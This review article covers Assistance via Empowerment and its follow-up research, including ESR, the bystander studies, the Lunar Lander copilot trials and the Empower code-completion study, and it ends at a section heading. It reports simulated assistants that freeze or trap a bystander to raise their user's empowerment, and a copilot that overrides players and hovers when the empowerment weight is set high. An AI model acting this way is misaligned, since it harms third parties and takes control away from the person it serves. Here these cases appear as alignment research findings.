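# Assistance via Empowerment: follow-up research and reception

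## The 2020 proposal and what reviewers made of it

Assistance via Empowerment (AvE) is a method for training an AI assistant to help a person without first working out what that person wants. The assistant earns reward for increasing the person's control over their surroundings, on the reasoning that someone with more control can more easily reach whatever goal they have. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) presented the method at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The first author, Yuqing Du, did the work at UC Berkeley and is now a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind.

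Most earlier assistants relied on goal inference, in which the assistant watches what a person does, estimates their goal and helps them achieve it. Researchers often set this up as an "assistance game", in which person and assistant work for the same reward but only the person knows its details. The assistant has to infer those details from behaviour, and Du and colleagues point out that this can fail. Models of human behaviour often treat people as roughly rational with some random error, but real people err in other ways. The list of candidate goals may also omit the real one, or be so long that a few observed actions cannot identify the right one. The assistant can then pursue the wrong goal.

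Their example is a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens that. A robot rewarded for increasing the person's control would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because the person does not fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C. Du and colleagues also worried about how a robot should help when the goal is clear. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry the person down it or move the objects aside. Rewarding control favours moving the objects, because the person can then walk down the hallway themselves.

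### Empowerment in bits

AvE's measure of control dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as the most information an agent's possible actions can carry about what the agent later senses. They wanted a general-purpose drive for artificial agents and animals, and summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." AvE applies the definition to the later state of the world rather than to what the agent senses.

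The definition rests on mutual information. Suppose an observer has to guess where a person will end up. Entropy, written H(S), measures how uncertain the observer is, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Now the observer learns which actions the person took. Some uncertainty may remain, written H(S | A), and the drop from the first figure to the second is the mutual information between actions and outcome:

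I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The size of the drop depends on how often the person picks each action. Empowerment uses whichever mix of actions makes it largest, a maximum that information theorists call channel capacity:

E(s) = max over p(A | s) of I(A; S | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of actions, S is the state after the last action, and the designer chooses how many actions to look ahead. The distribution p(A | s) is used only to measure empowerment, not to predict how the person will behave.

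A person on a grid with a block on each of the four sides can try to step in any direction or stay put, but they always end up on the same square. There is only one reachable state, so the observer has nothing to be uncertain about and empowerment is 0 bits. With one block gone, the person can stay or step out. If they do each half the time, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty and loses all of it on learning the action, so empowerment is 1 bit. With all four blocks gone, the person can reach five squares, and empowerment is about 2.3 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, derive the general rule that when each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

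That rule fails when chance decides the outcome, because only outcomes the person can bring about add to empowerment. If a gust of wind puts the person on the open square half the time, whatever they try to do, two outcomes still occur. But the observer can't learn anything about the outcome from the action, so empowerment is back to zero.

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on their grid. An agent on an empty grid has about 5.93 bits of empowerment over five steps. A fixed box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks some paths. A box the agent can push raises it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also control where the box ends up. The measure did not have to be changed to account for the box, which is a large part of its appeal. But it also doesn't account for whether moving the box is of any use to the agent.

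*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) extended this work from an agent's own empowerment to someone else's. Its computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), its own empowerment (0.2) and its influence on what the player senses (0.3). Death means zero empowerment, so the companion had reason to shoot enemies who threatened the player. The evidence was qualitative and came from observing the companion in a set of staged scenes.

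Salge and Polani (2017) came even closer to AvE in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. They had a simulated robot choose its position to maximise a human's empowerment, and the best place was in front of a laser beam that blocked the human's way. They acknowledged that the robot must identify the human and know what the human can do and perceive, and that a short time horizon will miss the later benefits of restrictions such as environmental laws. AvE added a comparison with goal inference and an experiment in which human players steered a simulated lunar lander.

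### The reward and its shortcut

AvE trains the assistant by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error toward a higher total reward. The reward at each moment is

R = R_original + c_emp × E_human

None of the terms refers to a goal that the assistant has guessed. R_original covers whatever the assistant should care about regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in their current state, and c_emp, which the designer sets at zero or above, weights that estimate.

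E_human is hard to compute. It can be calculated exactly on small grids, but with continuous positions and speeds, the available methods were too slow for an assistant that learns while a person waits at the controls. Du and colleagues therefore used a stand-in called the variance proxy. From the current state, the computer simulates a handful of futures (ten in the lunar lander experiments) with randomly chosen actions. It records the final state of each future as a list of numbers and calculates the variance of those states, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. This variance replaces E_human in the reward.

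The idea builds on *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), in which Salge, Glackin and Polani sampled futures and counted the distinct end states. Counting is useless in continuous space, where almost every sampled end state is distinct, so Du and colleagues used the spread of the end states as a proxy instead. To check this proxy, they plotted it for a swinging pendulum, whose empowerment is known, and found that it correctly peaked with the pendulum upright.

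Variance can still be higher for a person who has fewer options. Suppose one person can choose to end up at position 0 or position 10, with no chance involved. The variance is 25 and empowerment is 1 bit. Another person can choose among positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives twice the options and 2 bits of empowerment, but a variance of only 1.25. An assistant that used variance as its proxy would prefer the first situation by a factor of twenty. Variance also depends on the units, so switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by ten thousand without changing empowerment. Later researchers, including Myers and colleagues, had reason to want something better. Their *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a learned estimator called ESR.

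### Blocks on a grid

Du and colleagues compared empowerment directly with goal inference in a simulated gridworld. A simulated person heads greedily for a goal square but cannot move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move blocks to neighbouring free squares, and it sees the blocks and the person but not the goal. The person starts either in the centre with a block on every side, which is the harder version, or in a corner behind two blocks. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

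The goal-inference assistant kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after each of the person's moves. The candidates were either two squares or every square on the grid. For the empowerment assistant, the computer sampled 1,000 futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The table gives success rates and the mean number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Start in the centre | Start in a corner |
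|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |
| Variance proxy | 100%, 6.71 steps | 99%, 8.79 steps |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |

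Empowerment never failed, but from the centre it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list. The average of 2.27 steps for the long list is misleadingly low because it excludes the half of trials in which the person never arrived.

The failures all began when an assistant with a wrong or uncertain guess about the goal put a block down on the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and they stayed that way until time ran out. Empowerment avoids this because a block beside the person takes away a square they could reach. Du and colleagues note that a stalled goal-inference assistant could recover by switching to empowerment, and suggest hybrids of the two methods as future work.

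Much of the gap in the centre comes from a single deadlock, which a fairly crude rule for noticing a stalled person might break. From the corner, where there were fewer blocks to misplace, goal inference with a bad list still succeeded at least 90% of the time. The experiment shows that a wrong list of goals can do real damage and that empowerment is immune to this particular kind of damage, but it gives little idea of how often a better-built goal-inference assistant would fail.

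### The reviews

Four anonymous NeurIPS reviewers read *AvE* (2020), and all ended up in favour of acceptance. The meta-reviewer called the paper "a good step forward" and expected follow-up work, but named the simple test worlds and the assumptions about noise as clear limits.

Reviewers mostly criticized the proxy. The first doubted that the work counted as an application of empowerment, because the proxy was so different from the original definition, and asked how the choice of state description affected it. The second complained that the paper switched between exact empowerment and the proxy as if evidence for one were evidence for the other. This complaint is fair, because the paper tested exact empowerment with a simulated person on a grid but used only the proxy with human participants.

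The fourth reviewer gave the most telling example, which involved a wheelchair crossing a road. A wheelchair that uses a pedestrian crossing will almost certainly reach the other side. If it jaywalks, the possible end states are more spread out, so a wheelchair that followed the proxy might choose to jaywalk. Empowerment itself does not count outcomes that the drivers decide, because knowing the occupant's actions would not help an observer predict them. The same reviewer suspected that the older sampling method suited only environments without randomness, and Salge and Polani had written that it works well only with discrete states and deterministic dynamics that do not spread out too much. The reviewer also asked whether the proxy would reward keeping the lunar lander in the air, a failure that Du and colleagues do report for high values of c_emp.

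In response, Du and colleagues ran the proxy on the gridworld, as this reviewer had asked, and added the results to the published paper. From the centre it succeeded in every trial, averaging 6.71 steps. From the corner it failed once in a hundred trials, which Du and colleagues explain by noting that an inaccurate estimate can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal. The fourth reviewer was convinced and raised the score. The results show that the proxy is good enough on a grid, but they don't address the jaywalking case, because Du and colleagues describe no traffic-like randomness in that grid. Their final text lists noise that varies from state to state as a weakness of the method.

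The third reviewer raised a problem that better estimation would not fix. The reviewer noted that in both the gridworld and the lunar lander, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. Neither task could therefore show what happens when it doesn't. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) have since proved that a robot can maximise a person's empowerment while leaving them unable to reach any goal they might have. In their example, a person has three steps and might hold any of four goals. A robot can either let the person reach the goals, or block them and provide a board of seven unrelated switches. The switches give 9 bits of empowerment and the goals about 3.7, so a robot that maximises empowerment chooses the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues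 count whole paths through the world, whereas AvE counts end states, but the robot would make the same choice if it counted end states, which gives 6 bits for the switches and about 2.3 for the goals.

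## Later assistants tested in simulation

Reviewers trusted the variance proxy less than any other part of AvE, and much of the later work in simulation is an attempt to replace it. Two groups built new assistants and compared them with AvE. A third group accepted the general approach and measured how such an assistant affects other people nearby.

### Counting the states someone can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) proposed the simplest replacement in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022. Their assistant earns reward for another agent's "choice", which in its basic form is the number of different states that agent can reach within n steps.

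This count ranks situations exactly as empowerment does in a world without randomness. When chance plays a part, the rankings can differ, because choice also counts outcomes that the agent doesn't control. For example, if the wind may or may not blow a person onto the next square, that person has zero empowerment but a choice of two.

Counting becomes impractical when there are very many states, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also defined two versions based on entropy. The first is the entropy of the agent's state n steps ahead, which is the formula for mutual information with only the H(S) term kept. The second, called immediate choice, is the entropy of the agent's next action. It requires only a model of what the agent will probably do next, without simulating futures. An agent with a single sensible move scores low.

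These assistants were tested in three environments where the other agent's success depended on help. In a gridworld, the assistant could open a door for the other agent. In a foraging game, some food took two agents to collect. In a game of tag, the assistant could protect the other agent from its pursuers. Although the assistants never saw the other agent's goal, they did about as well as assistants that learned from the shared task reward, and sometimes better.

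The gridworld also showed that an assistant with a short planning horizon could end up blocking the other agent's path. An assistant that looks only a few steps ahead gains little by clearing a corridor if most of the space beyond it is too many steps away.

AvE was also sensitive to the horizon when Franzmeyer and colleagues ran it in the same gridworld. It opened the door only for horizons of two to five steps and left the path clear only for horizons of one or two, so it did both only at n = 2. The test was small and used a grid chosen by a rival method's designers, but it points to a practical problem. Someone who deploys an assistant has to pick a horizon in advance, and neither objective provides a way to determine which one will work.

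### Learning how much a person's actions matter

ESR, the method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, learns from experience how much the person's actions matter, whereas choice leaves those actions out of the calculation. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the AvE paper, also worked on ESR. Researchers have used related objectives in interfaces for controlling robots remotely and in robots that navigate among people. Myers and colleagues point out that the interface work looks only one step ahead.

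ESR maximises effective empowerment, which is calculated from the mix of actions a person actually takes instead of the mix that would give them the most influence. Suppose someone faces two open doors that lead to different rooms. Their empowerment is 1 bit however they behave. Their effective empowerment is 1 bit if they use the doors equally often, about 0.47 bits if they go left nine times in ten, and zero if they always go left. If they always go left, an assistant that maximises effective empowerment could lock the door on the right without lowering its score.

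Myers and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the assistant focuses on states that people try to reach. It also makes estimation easier, since the assistant only needs data on behaviour it has seen. The drawback is that the assistant gives no value to an option nobody has used yet, such as a fire exit.

For a single moment, the quantity is

I(A; S⁺ | s) = average of log [ P(S⁺ | s, A) / P(S⁺ | s) ]

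Here s is the current state, A is the person's action and S⁺ is the state at some random later time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later. With γ at 0.9, it is about ten steps on average. The fraction compares how likely the later state is once the person's action is known with how likely it was before. Effective empowerment adds up these values over the whole interaction and gives later moments less weight:

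E = expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Because the objective sums over future steps, training also rewards the assistant for leading the person into situations where they will have more influence later. When Myers and colleagues trained a version on the present step alone, it did far worse.

ESR can't look up the two probabilities in the fraction, so it learns to predict the future twice, once with the person's action and once without it. The method is contrastive learning. The computer records the person and the assistant acting together, then presents a neural network with a batch of moments and a batch of later states. The network learns to match each moment with the state that really followed. For the first prediction, the network receives the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action. For the second, it receives only the state and the assistant's action.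 After enough training, each score reflects how much more likely a particular later state is than it would be on average. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores:

r = [φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)] · ψ(g)

φ and φ′ are the two predictions, each a list of numbers, and ψ(g) is a similar list that describes the later state g. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The assistant's action is a_R and the person's is a_H.

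Suppose the person drops an onion into a pot, which raises the predicted chance of a finished soup from 20% to 80%. If the soup gets made, the assistant earns 2 bits, because the onion made that outcome four times as likely. If the assistant has shut off the stove, the onion doesn't change the chance of soup, and the assistant earns nothing. The reward is negative when the outcome is one that the person's action made less likely. The average reward over all outcomes is the mutual information.

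This calculation works only if the assistant can see what the person does at every step. In a computer game, it can read the key presses. A household robot would need a definition of what counts as an action and a way to recognise actions on camera. Myers and colleagues list this among ESR's main limitations.

### A floor under the average reward

Myers and colleagues also proved a connection between effective empowerment and how well people do by their own lights, which they believe is the first such result. Their Theorem 3.1 is

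√E ≤ (β / e) × J

J is the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. The number β describes how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. A person with β near zero acts almost at random, and one with a high β nearly always chooses the best action.

The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over states, so the person is equally likely to value any state, and that every state is reachable. It also assumes that the person is noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value to them, and that the horizon is long, with γ close to 1.

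The proof depends on how much the person's actions reveal about their goal. An action taken now helps predict where the person will be far enough into the future only because it reveals that goal. A noisily rational person's actions reveal much about their goal only if those actions earn noticeably more reward than random ones would. High effective empowerment therefore requires a fairly high average reward.

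The theorem implies that J is at least (e/β) × √E, but raising this lower bound need not raise J. With β at 2, an increase in E from 0.09 to 0.16 raises the bound from about 0.41 to 0.54, yet the person's actual average could still fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Even if the average rises, a person with one particular goal may lose while people with other goals gain. For the same E, the bound is also lower for someone who acts more precisely, because their β is higher.

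The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the person is as likely to care about the position of a switch as about anything else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' robot, which offers switches in place of goals, therefore doesn't contradict it. Real people's goals are far more concentrated. Myers and colleagues say the argument can be adapted to other distributions of goals, but it then needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. An assistant would have to know something about people's goals to apply that correction.

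### Harder grids and a shared kitchen

The first experiments used AvE's gridworld with two, five, seven and ten blocks. With two blocks, ESR and AvE earned similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did clearly better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random.

This result is surprising because in Du and colleagues' tests, AvE freed a person from four surrounding blocks in every trial. One extra block seems unlikely to explain such a large drop in performance by itself. The two papers also place the blocks and train the assistants differently, so the new results show that AvE is fragile but not exactly what makes it fail.

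The second set of experiments used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points for delivering dishes. ESR works from an image-like grid of the whole kitchen. The "human" was a program trained to copy recorded play, a method called behavioural cloning. Reward inference, another baseline, is a form of goal inference.

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Random assistant | Reward inference | AvE |
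|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 59.36 | 60.33 | 36.71 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 6.02 | 5.96 | 5.69 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 69.26 | 39.24 | 5.13 |

ESR has the highest score in every kitchen, but the largest gaps are the least informative. In the Cramped Room, ESR scored almost eighteen times as much as AvE, mainly because AvE scored so low. Reward inference also scored well below the random assistant there. In the Coordination Ring, both baselines scored about the same as the random assistant. A poorly estimated reward can easily produce scores below random, since training still gives the assistant some fixed habit, and in a narrow kitchen that habit may leave it standing in the way.

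The random assistant is therefore the more useful baseline. ESR beat it by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, 40% in the Coordination Ring and 32% in the Cramped Room. These are solid gains for an assistant that never learns what the dishes are worth, but because both baselines are weak, they don't show how ESR would compare with a goal-inference assistant that worked properly in these kitchens.

In one Coordination Ring episode, the ESR assistant waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot would presumably have produced a soup sooner, but ESR's reward favours building on what the human has just done.

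None of these experiments involved real people. A cloned player doesn't get annoyed, change strategy or learn to exploit the assistant. ESR also learns by trial and error alongside the human it is helping, which a real person could find tiresome.

### The person who is not being helped

Both new assistants served one agent and ignored everyone else's interests. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied how this affects other people. They placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in the same gridworld. The user and the bystander each had their own goals, and the assistant worked only for the user.

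They define bystander disempowerment as a loss relative to a reference assistant, for instance one that acts at random:

D = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

J_B is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The measure can detect harms that a check on reachable states would miss. For example, a bystander who gets through a door only when the assistant happens to open it can still reach the next room, but their own actions no longer determine whether they do.

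The estimate in the experiments is cruder than the definition. The computer tries each of the bystander's possible first actions, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining steps and records where the bystander ends up. This measures how much freedom the current arrangement of boxes and people leaves the bystander, but doesn't account for what the trained assistant would do next.

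Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four set-ups that gave the assistant different abilities. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the set-up. With goal inference, the main alternative, the range was 49% to 96%. A plausible reason for the difference is that an assistant focused on one destination gains nothing by keeping other routes open, while an assistant that opens up space for the user sometimes opens it up for the bystander too.

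These percentages come from layouts in which the user could gain a lot of freedom and the bystander could lose a lot, so they don't estimate how often the problem would arise in ordinary surroundings. The program that generated the layouts started the user boxed in and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path.

In one hand-designed layout, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway and trapped the bystander. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone, but the assistant had no reason to prefer that harmless option. Yang and colleagues also prove that a bystander ends up worse off overall when the assistant's harmful moves take away more than its other moves give back. This follows almost directly from adding up the gains and losses, and it doesn't predict which environments or objectives will produce harmful moves.

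In one layout, the assistant could move any box and could also freeze the bystander for four time steps. As training went on, the assistant froze the bystander more and more often, and the user's empowerment rose. The reward had no term for the bystander. Freezing probably helped because it kept the bystander from moving into squares the user could have used and made the results of the user's actions easier to predict.

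One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective on a separate set of 110 layouts, which varied the goals and a key in a single floor plan. The original objective had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of those 106 and did not significantly change it in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user's reward fell significantly. In one layout they examined more closely, the user still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one.

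Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, and someone who buys a personal assistant may not accept it. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is hard to know on a crowded pavement.

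## Tests with people, from a lunar lander to code suggestions

The assistants above helped simulated people. The main tests with human participants involved a copilot for a simulated spacecraft and, five years later, a language model that suggests code.

### A copilot for the lander

Du and colleagues tested AvE with people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags move from game to game, and most people find the game very hard. In the tests, the player and a copilot steered the same craft, an arrangement called shared autonomy. The copilot received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It replaced an input only when it rated that input clearly worse than the best alternative.

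Du and colleagues trained two versions of the copilot. Both earned reward for landing at the flags, and one also earned a bonus from the variance proxy, with c_emp set to 0.001. The landing reward gave both versions a reason to infer the player's destination from the player's inputs. The experiment therefore tests whether empowerment improves an assistant that already learns about the goal indirectly. It does not test the stronger claim that empowerment can replace goal inference.

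Assistance via Empowerment first paired the copilots with four deliberately flawed computer pilots. One, which took a wrong action 30% of the time, landed in 30.7% of games with the empowerment copilot, 8.5% with the plain one and 11.6% alone. Another, which kept repeating its previous action, did about equally well with either copilot (37.3% and 38.4%). The other two, one that never acted and one that never used the main engine, landed about 10% of the time with empowerment and 3% to 6% without.

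Then 20 people played. Each practised for 25 games, then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The order varied between participants so that improvement with practice could not favour either copilot. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the pilot that repeats itself, and they kept learning as each person played. On average, participants landed 17% of the time with the plain copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot (p < 0.0001).

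The survey results are weaker. Participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 to 7. With seven comparisons, chance can easily produce one that looks significant, so Du and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies each p-value by seven. Participants agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55), and this was the only difference that remained significant (corrected p = 0.007). They also agreed more strongly that they had enough control over the craft (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.175).

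That second result matters more for AvE, because the method is supposed to provide control. Participants' comments suggest why the result was unclear. The copilot steadied and slowed the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Most could use the extra stability to steer to the flags, so they got better at landing despite the loss of direct control. When asked which copilot they preferred, participants most often chose the strongest possible preference for empowerment, but the mean was only 4.9 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

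Du and colleagues point out that stabilisation emerged without anyone programming it in. But they didn't compare the copilot with one trained only to keep the craft slow and level, so the study can't show whether empowerment has any advantage over that simpler aim.

The good result also depended on the weight given to empowerment, c_emp, which Du and colleagues found by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 on the simulated pilots. When c_emp was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, sometimes preventing a landing. The proxy presumably rewarded the copilot for staying in the air, because a craft in mid-air can drift in many directions, while one that has landed has mostly finished moving. Commentators have since disagreed about what the hovering shows.

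### Stopping where a choice begins

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to code completion, where a model suggests the next piece of a program and the programmer accepts or rejects it and continues typing. Long suggestions often start well but then include a wrong assumption that the programmer has to find and fix. Their method, Empower, trains the model to write the predictable part and then stop.

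Training starts with a finished program cut at a random point. A language model reads the part before the cut and assigns a probability to each token that follows (a token is a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens from the cut up to a given point gives the likelihood of that stretch. Empower finds the longest stretch whose likelihood stays above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η, and trains the assistant to write only that stretch.

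Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The running products are 0.90, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With η at 0.32, the threshold is 0.80 and the assistant learns to stop after two tokens. With η at 4, the threshold is 0.0625 and it learns to write all four, including the unlikely last one.

The rule also limits length, because the product shrinks with every token. At the stricter setting, a run of tokens that are each 98% certain ends after ten, even if the programmer has nothing to decide there.

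The connection with empowerment runs through the effective empowerment of the programmer's next token:

I(token; later text) = H(token) − H(token | later text)

Both terms are conditioned on the program so far. The first measures how hard the token is to predict, and the second measures how hard it would still be to predict for someone who had seen the later text. Empower drops the second term, which leaves an upper bound on empowerment. It estimates this bound from the probability of the token that was written. If the bound is low, the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write the token.

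A high bound, on the other hand, doesn't show that the choice matters. Whether to call a variable "total" or "result" is hard to predict and usually trivial, yet Empower leaves the choice to the programmer. An exact calculation might do the same, because the name reappears in later code and so has a lasting effect on the text.

Unlike ESR, Empower uses only a single step and does not measure whether the programmer has more influence afterwards. The assumption is that a programmer spared the boilerplate will soon reach a choice worth making. But Empower needs only a collection of text, without ratings or trial and error with a person.

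### A simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues present Empower as a way to learn from text that people wrote. In their experiments, however, language models wrote the training programs to try to solve 4,138 problems from the competition site Codeforces. The researchers kept both the correct and incorrect solutions.

They tested the assistants on 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A larger language model played the programmer, writing up to ten tokens at a time between suggestions. Empower used η = 0.32. They compared it with untrained models, with or without a cap on length, and with models trained to write stretches of fixed or random length. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

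| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, although its lead in the fifth is about the size of the standard error. Its average gain over a baseline model trained on 20-token stretches is about 107%. The original abstract gave this average as 192%, which matches only the pairing of the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer, where success rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. The abstract of the version accepted at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, omits the figure and cites the user study instead, though *Training LLM Agents to Empower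 Humans* still describes the method as a framework for aligned AI agents.

The simulation probably favours a cautious assistant, because the simulated programmer could not change code once it was in the program, which made any accepted mistake permanent. Ellis and colleagues also did not report how the simulated programmers performed without an assistant. Each was a much larger model than its assistant, so some of Empower's advantage may come from interfering less.

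Ellis and colleagues also warn that a high acceptance rate does not necessarily mean good help, since a programmer can accept a plausible suggestion that contains a bug. For example, with the Llama programmer, an untrained Llama assistant capped at ten tokens had 54% of its suggestions accepted, against 32% for Empower, but the resulting programs passed only 15.6% of the time. The researchers therefore added a score that gives a correct program less credit the more text the programmer had to read and write, with each token written counting five times as much as each token read. Empower led on that score in every pairing too.

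### Eighteen programmers

The user study had 18 participants, who each worked on one of two Python problems: simulating a player walking across a grid with lava, or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants spent up to 25 minutes on the problem alone, then up to 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random and hidden from both participants and researchers.

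Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One had Empower training with η = 4, and the other had no Empower training and its suggestions were capped at 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose these two because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them. Participants in the main study therefore used a much more permissive version of Empower than the simulated programmers did.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, which counts only results in Empower's favour. A two-sided test gives 0.031, still below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but this difference is not significant (p = 0.24).

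Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained model's. The reported p-value of 0.0002 is about what a test gives if it treats all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent. But only 18 people responded to them, each with their own habits, so the evidence is probably weaker than a p-value that low would usually mean. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. By these averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so Empower's rate was higher because it made fewer suggestions, even though people accepted fewer in total.

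Participants later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, 26% fewer than the 12.91 with the untrained model. But Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter, at 43.6 characters against 82.2, which leaves less to delete. Ellis and colleagues say the untrained model's suggestions often rested on wrong assumptions about what the user wanted, and a shorter suggestion has less room for such assumptions.

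The study gives decent evidence that people prefer this assistant to an untrained model that writes twice as much. It doesn't show whether they prefer the assistant because of where it stops. A model trained to write equally short suggestions that stop at arbitrary points would have been a better comparison, and the simulation had already included such models. None of the measures shows whether participants wrote better programs or had more influence over the result.

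Coding agents have also moved far beyond autocomplete. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026) describes no longer writing code by hand and usually first seeing an implementation when it arrives for review. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could take the actions its user would predictably take, but they tested only short competition-style problems. An agent working through a whole project makes many choices that its user never sees, and it would need some way to decide which ones are worth interrupting the user for.

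### Control that people find for themselves

AvE assumes that control is useful to people whatever they want. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of whether people who explore well without instructions also gain more control. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older play Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players collect materials and build tools, for up to 20 minutes. The players received no objective and saw no score.

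Lidayan and colleagues used the recordings to calculate how varied each player's situations were (entropy), how much new information the player's actions produced, and how much empowerment the player had discovered. They calculated empowerment only from what had happened when that player tried each action. If a player facing a tree has found that one button yields wood and the others change nothing, that situation counts for 1 bit, and the total is the sum over all situations. Actions the player has never tried add little.

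Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, but information gain showed no such link. A player can gain a lot of information by pressing every button everywhere, even though most presses do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept growing, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may guide early exploration and empowerment may matter more later.

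Some of the correlation follows from the choice of measures. Achievements in Crafter mark the meaningful changes that a player can bring about, and discovered empowerment rises as a player learns to make such changes. A player who chased achievements for their own sake would therefore score well on both. The study supports a link between exploring well and gaining control, but it doesn't show that people seek control for its own sake or would welcome it from an assistant.

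Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They used the term for false beliefs, and for judgments or actions at odds with a person's own values, all of which can occur without any loss of the capacity that AvE tries to increase. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. This is a reason for caution about using people's preferences, as the Empower study did, to judge whether an assistant empowers them.

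## Arguments about preserving options and seeking power

Experiments on grids and code suggestions can't settle whether it would be safe to give a very capable AI the aim of increasing people's control. The debate about this draws on attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method slightly older than AvE. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced AUP, which also protects options, but protects the agent's own options instead of a person's.

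### A limit on the agent's own abilities

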